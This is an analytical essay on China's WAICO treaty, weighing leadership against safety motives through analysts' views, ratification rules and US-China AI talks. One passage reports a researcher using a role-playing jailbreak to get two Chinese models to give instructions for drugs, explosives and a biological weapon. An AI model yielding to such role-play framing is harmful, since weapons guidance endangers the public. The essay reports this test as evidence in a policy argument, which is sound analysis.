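Founding members are not yet full members in law, because signing the Agreement shows only that a government intends to join, and ratification makes the treaty binding on it. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the Agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 to do so. The decision does not mention depositing a ratification document, the formal step by which a state normally notifies the other parties that it has ratified.

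The Agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so it needs at least two more. This is a low threshold even among recent AI treaties. The Council of Europe's AI treaty requires five ratifications, including three from the Council's member states. Magliveras sees the advantage of an early start but worries that an organization with three members would defeat its purpose.

Three days after the vote, Guo said that China, as WAICO's initiator and host, had acted first and would push to get the organization running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. He gave no opening date or work programme and named no secretary-general in the remarks Yicai reported. In August, SESEC had described the leadership as unsettled.

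At first, the order in which countries ratify could matter more than how many do. If the Agreement took effect with China and two others, those three could adopt the rules of procedure, elect the first chairperson and set the scale of contributions before the other 35 had a vote. China would need only one partner to agree, although the two together could also outvote it. Governments that care how abstentions count, or how much company money the Council accepts, therefore have a reason to ratify early.

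## Is it a bid for leadership, a safety signal, or both?

Analysts mostly agree on what China has built in WAICO but disagree on why. Outsiders can't observe Chinese leaders' motives directly, so it helps to ask what a government would do to bid for leadership that it wouldn't do to signal safety, or vice versa.

### A test of motives

Leadership here means influence over AI rules, markets for Chinese technology, diplomatic support and prestige. If China mainly wants leadership, it would recruit many countries quickly, host the organization itself, offer what its companies already sell and avoid rules that constrain those companies. If it mainly wants to make AI less dangerous, it would pay for testing, accept outside checks on Chinese developers and try hard to involve the United States, home to most of the other frontier laboratories.

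A statement that is easy to make is weak evidence of either motive, because a government with either one might make it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. In an example with invented numbers, an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government sincerely worries about AI, and that a sincere government would call for "safe and controllable" AI 95 per cent of the time and an insincere one 90 per cent. Hearing the call should raise the observer's estimate of sincerity from 50 to about 51 per cent. If the government instead let foreign inspectors into its best laboratory, which a sincere one might do 40 per cent of the time and an insincere one 5 per cent, the estimate should rise to about 89 per cent.

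The Action Plan provides almost no evidence of whether China is seeking leadership, signaling concern about safety, or both. It bound nobody, and a government seeking leadership or one concerned about safety could have published its safety point and its offers to the Global South word for word.

The Agreement is better evidence because it binds China, which will host the organization, pay contributions and sit in a Council that can outvote it. But a country seeking leadership would gladly accept these terms, and none of them slows a Chinese laboratory. The Agreement also gives WAICO no separate function for reducing risk, which counts against reading it as a safety project. This evidence is only moderate, because hardly any other member has a frontier developer. An inspection regime would have covered China and almost nobody else, so a government worried about dangerous AI could sensibly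 raise the issue in another forum.

The leadership's statements to its own officials are somewhat more revealing than its statements to foreigners, since the officials have to act on them. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, notes that the State Council's 2017 AI plan put a stronger international position ahead of security and economic growth among AI's benefits. When regulators issued a new AI safety framework in 2025, an accompanying expert commentary said it would win foreign trust and so help Chinese AI expand globally. The commentary is unusually direct evidence that some Chinese safety work also serves a commercial and diplomatic purpose.

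### The case for leadership

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment two months before the signing, Basu notes that China had to accept an American-designed system of internet governance in the 1990s and for years gained influence abroad mainly by exporting equipment. He argues that it now wants to rewrite the norms too. He expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among members and then take their common position to the UN. He also points to American withdrawal from bodies such as the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online. His evidence is stronger on China's opportunity and past behavior than on how it would use WAICO, which did not yet exist.

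Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argues that WAICO could gradually build influence without replacing any existing forum. His comments appear in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from CEIAS, an Asian studies institute in Bratislava. He says WAICO could make a state-centred approach to AI seem normal by convening governments, training officials and coordinating standards, and its members could then promote that approach in more influential forums. Caster cites China's preference for the intergovernmental parts of UN digital policy over the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society have a larger role. He considers the bid "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

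*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) explains in more detail how Chinese rules could spread and how that would harm American companies. It discusses the Action Plan but not WAICO. Under one Chinese standard, TC260-003, developers must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information, which includes politically sensitive material. If other countries copied such rules, Chinese models would already comply. An American company would have to build a special version, censor its product or leave the market.

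Wong and Fedasiuk think such rules spread mainly through infrastructure. Since 2017, Chinese companies' investments and contracts for digital infrastructure abroad have passed $22 billion across 106 countries. A ministry that buys Chinese equipment and hires Chinese advisers may adopt Chinese rules for convenience. The figures show how widely Chinese companies operate, but there is much less evidence that governments copy China's rules. The clearest examples are joint AI standards that China has announced with Laos and Cambodia, both WAICO members. The Action Plan's point on standards relies on international bodies in which the United States also takes part.

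*How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, a commentary by Cronin and Lai for the Hudson Institute in Washington, takes the argument about dependence furthest. It argues that a country that builds its public services on Chinese chips, cloud computing, models and training will find it increasingly hard to switch away from them, and that Beijing will gain political leverage. Its main example is Indonesia, which tries to stay neutral between the United States and China but quickly endorsed WAICO. Alibaba and JD.com have invested in Indonesia's largest e-commerce platforms, and Huawei dominates its 5G networks.

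This shows that Indonesia is exposed to Chinese technology, but it doesn't show that Indonesia signed because of that exposure. Dependence would also be harder to escape with some technologies than with others. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can replace it fairly easily, but moving a national identity system to another supplier takes years. Cronin and Lai want the United States to offer its partners a complete American package instead. They say the aim would be to build up those countries' own abilities, but a complete package from any supplier creates some dependence.

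### What the signatures change

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, writes in the same collection as Caster that WAICO looks mostly like a framework for AI work China was already doing with individual countries, and that treating it as a norm-setting body may be the wrong place to start. The training workshops and cooperation centres that predate WAICO support her view.

Blablová's reply weakens the claim that WAICO is a new tool for writing rules, but not the claim that it increases Chinese influence. She expects it to bring China more partners, give it a standing group of supporters at the UN and create opportunities for Chinese AI. She thinks norms might spread more through installed systems than through documents, which is close to Wong and Fedasiuk's argument.

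In May 2026 Basu found that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy or backed the institutions it proposed, even though they used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars. Part of that finding was out of date within two months, when countries signed up to the organization. Like public statements, their signatures are weaker evidence that they share China's views, because a government that wants inexpensive training would sign regardless of what it thought about sovereignty or censorship.

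Growth also seems to have stalled. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* put the membership at 38 about a month after the signing, and the Chinese foreign ministry still counted 38 in November. Ratifications, paid contributions and common positions at the UN would be stronger evidence of support. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, in Australia's The Strategist, notes that China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but gained little support. WAICO has attracted more support so far, perhaps because it requires so little of its members.

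### The case for a safety signal

In late 2025, the journal Nature published an editorial titled "China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage". According to the China Media Project, the editorial argued that China's commitment to regulating AI made it well suited to lead internationally, and that other governments should "get on board" with WAICO.

Colville answered by testing two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. He used a simple role-playing trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier to obtain instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. OpenAI had already closed the loophole, and it terminated his accounts after one attempt. His results undercut the editorial's reasoning, because a heavily regulated company can still release an unsafe model, but a few tests on models that are now a year old prove little about the government's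 intentions.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, spoke at WAIC on the day Li proposed WAICO. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports that he compared AI to a tiger cub whose owner must either train it not to attack or get rid of it, and said that getting rid of AI was not possible. GMT8 Press' *Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton* (2025) reports that he called for an international community to work on AI safety. This call for cooperation was not an endorsement of WAICO.

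Chinese officials were at least willing to hear him. Concordia AI reported that he met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. The official accounts of the meetings do not specify which safety risks they discussed.

Xi's speech at WAIC in July 2026 is better evidence. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Paul Triolo recounts a leading AI safety researcher joking that Xi's safety comments "could have been written by me". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified it as Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as about how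 people use them.

Arcesati is not convinced that Chinese leaders share the safety community's fear of systems that pursue the wrong goals, because "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets human control in China as, in effect, control by party bodies such as the internet regulator. Still, Chinese officials and companies act on what Xi says. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the same forum as Arcesati, expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what developers can release. Rules that delayed Chinese models would be much stronger evidence than the speech.

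The evidence from China's AI safety institutions is mixed. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, cites official statements and the creation in February 2025 of CnAISDA, a network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. By July 2026, Triolo saw a maturing set of laboratories and standards bodies around it. But he found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most technically capable of them, could demand access to another company's model before release.

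### What Chinese regulators mean by safety

Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the Asia Society collection, left the same conference with a less favorable view than Triolo. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, such as keeping politically sensitive content out of a model's answers. The use of AI to make weapons received comparatively little attention. Developers treated safety as obeying rules and largely did not prioritize loss of control, though some safety institutes were taking that risk more seriously.

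Graylin relies on conversations with unnamed people, so nobody else can check how typical they were. But his account fits Colville's tests, in which closely regulated models still gave dangerous instructions. It also does not necessarily contradict Triolo's account, because Triolo mainly discusses the institutes that evaluate models and study their risks, while Graylin mainly discusses regulators and companies.

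Several of Graylin's contacts suggested, unprompted, an international standard for evaluating AI safety, modelled on the IAEA and possibly linked to the UN. A conference session also proposed shared test suites, mutual recognition of results and a common vocabulary for incidents. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies followed common procedures to avoid collisions without trusting each other. These proposals go further than anything in WAICO's treaty, but they came from people at a conference, not the Chinese government.

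### Competitive motives and useful work

Graylin describes two interpretations of WAICO. On the competitive view, China built it alongside the UN to set standards and create dependence before the UN produces anything binding, and it meant for Western democracies to be absent. On the complementary view, WAICO's training and computing projects match the Global Fund for AI that António Guterres has proposed, so the two could work together. Graylin thinks the competitive view is right about intent and the complementary view is right about substance. He therefore recommends that outsiders engage with WAICO, for example as observers or in technical work on evaluation.

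His judgement about intent fits the domestic documents and the choice of Shanghai. The claim about Western absence is weaker, since any state may apply and China pitched the idea to Germany and South Korea in 2025. His judgement about substance fits the training and computing projects, but not the function of aligning members' rules and standards, which has no obvious counterpart in the fund. That judgement is also based on promises, because WAICO has not yet announced a work programme.

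Governments want the practical work WAICO offers. Graylin reports that before the UN's first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, most non-government groups ranked safety first in their submissions, while governments put capacity building first. So a country that wanted followers among governments would offer roughly the same things as WAICO.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in DigiChina's forum how the two motives might reinforce each other. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that those models are near the frontier, China has to address foreign concerns if it wants to be a credible leader. On this account, China's ambition to lead could produce real safety work, although Lu leaves open whether China will do what it says.

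Graylin accepts the sceptics' point that China gives up little by making its openings. He would judge an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives outsiders something new to verify. This is a sensible standard for a government deciding whether to take part, but an arrangement could meet it without being evidence of China's motives.

### How governments have explained and answered WAICO

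Leaders who support WAICO have mostly spoken about opportunity and China's role. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said he appreciated China's leadership and believed WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of AI, Xinhua reported. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Cambodian and Thai prime ministers also offered warm congratulations, although Thailand was not among the first 37 members. These were ceremonial remarks reported by the host country. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, which was also not among the 37, gave a fuller argument at the conference. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, quotes him as saying that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and reports his view that countries must first be able to seize the opportunities.

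The United States has responded by organizing a rival group. The Next Web reported in August that the State Department had drafted, but not sent, a letter warning the 35 signatories of its AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives". The letter was meant to protect Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. The draft names neither China nor WAICO. Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, also linked the letter to WAICO's founding.

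No EU institution appears to have taken a public position on WAICO. Serbia, a candidate to join the EU, is a member of WAICO, and Caster urges Europe to treat this as a wake-up call.

India sent a delegation to WAIC but did not join the World AI Cooperation Organization. India's World attributes this to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to poor relations between the two countries. Even so, Indian companies are turning to Chinese open models to save money.

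At the UN, Guterres welcomed WAICO while promoting his own fund, so his support does not mean he wants WAICO to take over the UN's role.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The most direct safety cooperation has taken place outside WAICO. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York four days later and kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

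After Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two announcements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident.

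Both sides had promised another exchange by the end of November. On 11 November the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported that Bessent said the United States had begun work on a new round of dialogue and that the two countries were still setting up the channel.

Such a channel is a better test of concern about safety than WAICO's treaty, because using it means admitting a serious failure to a rival. But a country makes that admission only when it sends a warning, and the United States, not China, proposed the channel. American officials have also limited how far the talks can go. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Trump said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because the United States was well ahead, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

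### Would export limits break the promise of openness?

In July 2026, the same month Xi praised open-source AI in Shanghai, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Chatham House says officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. These reports described discussions, not a rule. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their models. He suggests that they may not have known of the plan, that officials may disagree about it, or that the limits may be narrower than the reports implied.

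The Action Plan would allow China to limit sharing of its best models, since it lets each country decide what is too sensitive to share. But such limits would be hard to reconcile with the broader promise to treat AI as an international public good, and with Xi's complaint that other countries overstretch national security. India's World quotes Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, who describes Chinese openness as openness to spreading Chinese capabilities, not to unrestricted flows of information. By that definition, China could restrict its best models and still promote the rest. Countries would keep the models they had already downloaded, but could no longer count on getting new ones.

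The reason for any limits would matter more than the limits themselves. Arcesati could not tell whether officials feared dangerous models or the leakage of Chinese know-how, but the design of a rule would offer a clue. A model that is too dangerous for foreigners to download is also too dangerous to post openly in China, so a safety rule would require testing and restrict public release everywhere. A rule that blocked only foreign users would look more like protection of a technological lead. Either rule would make Chinese AI less attractive abroad, so a real safety rule would require China to sacrifice some of that appeal. The Action Plan and the Agreement require no such sacrifice.
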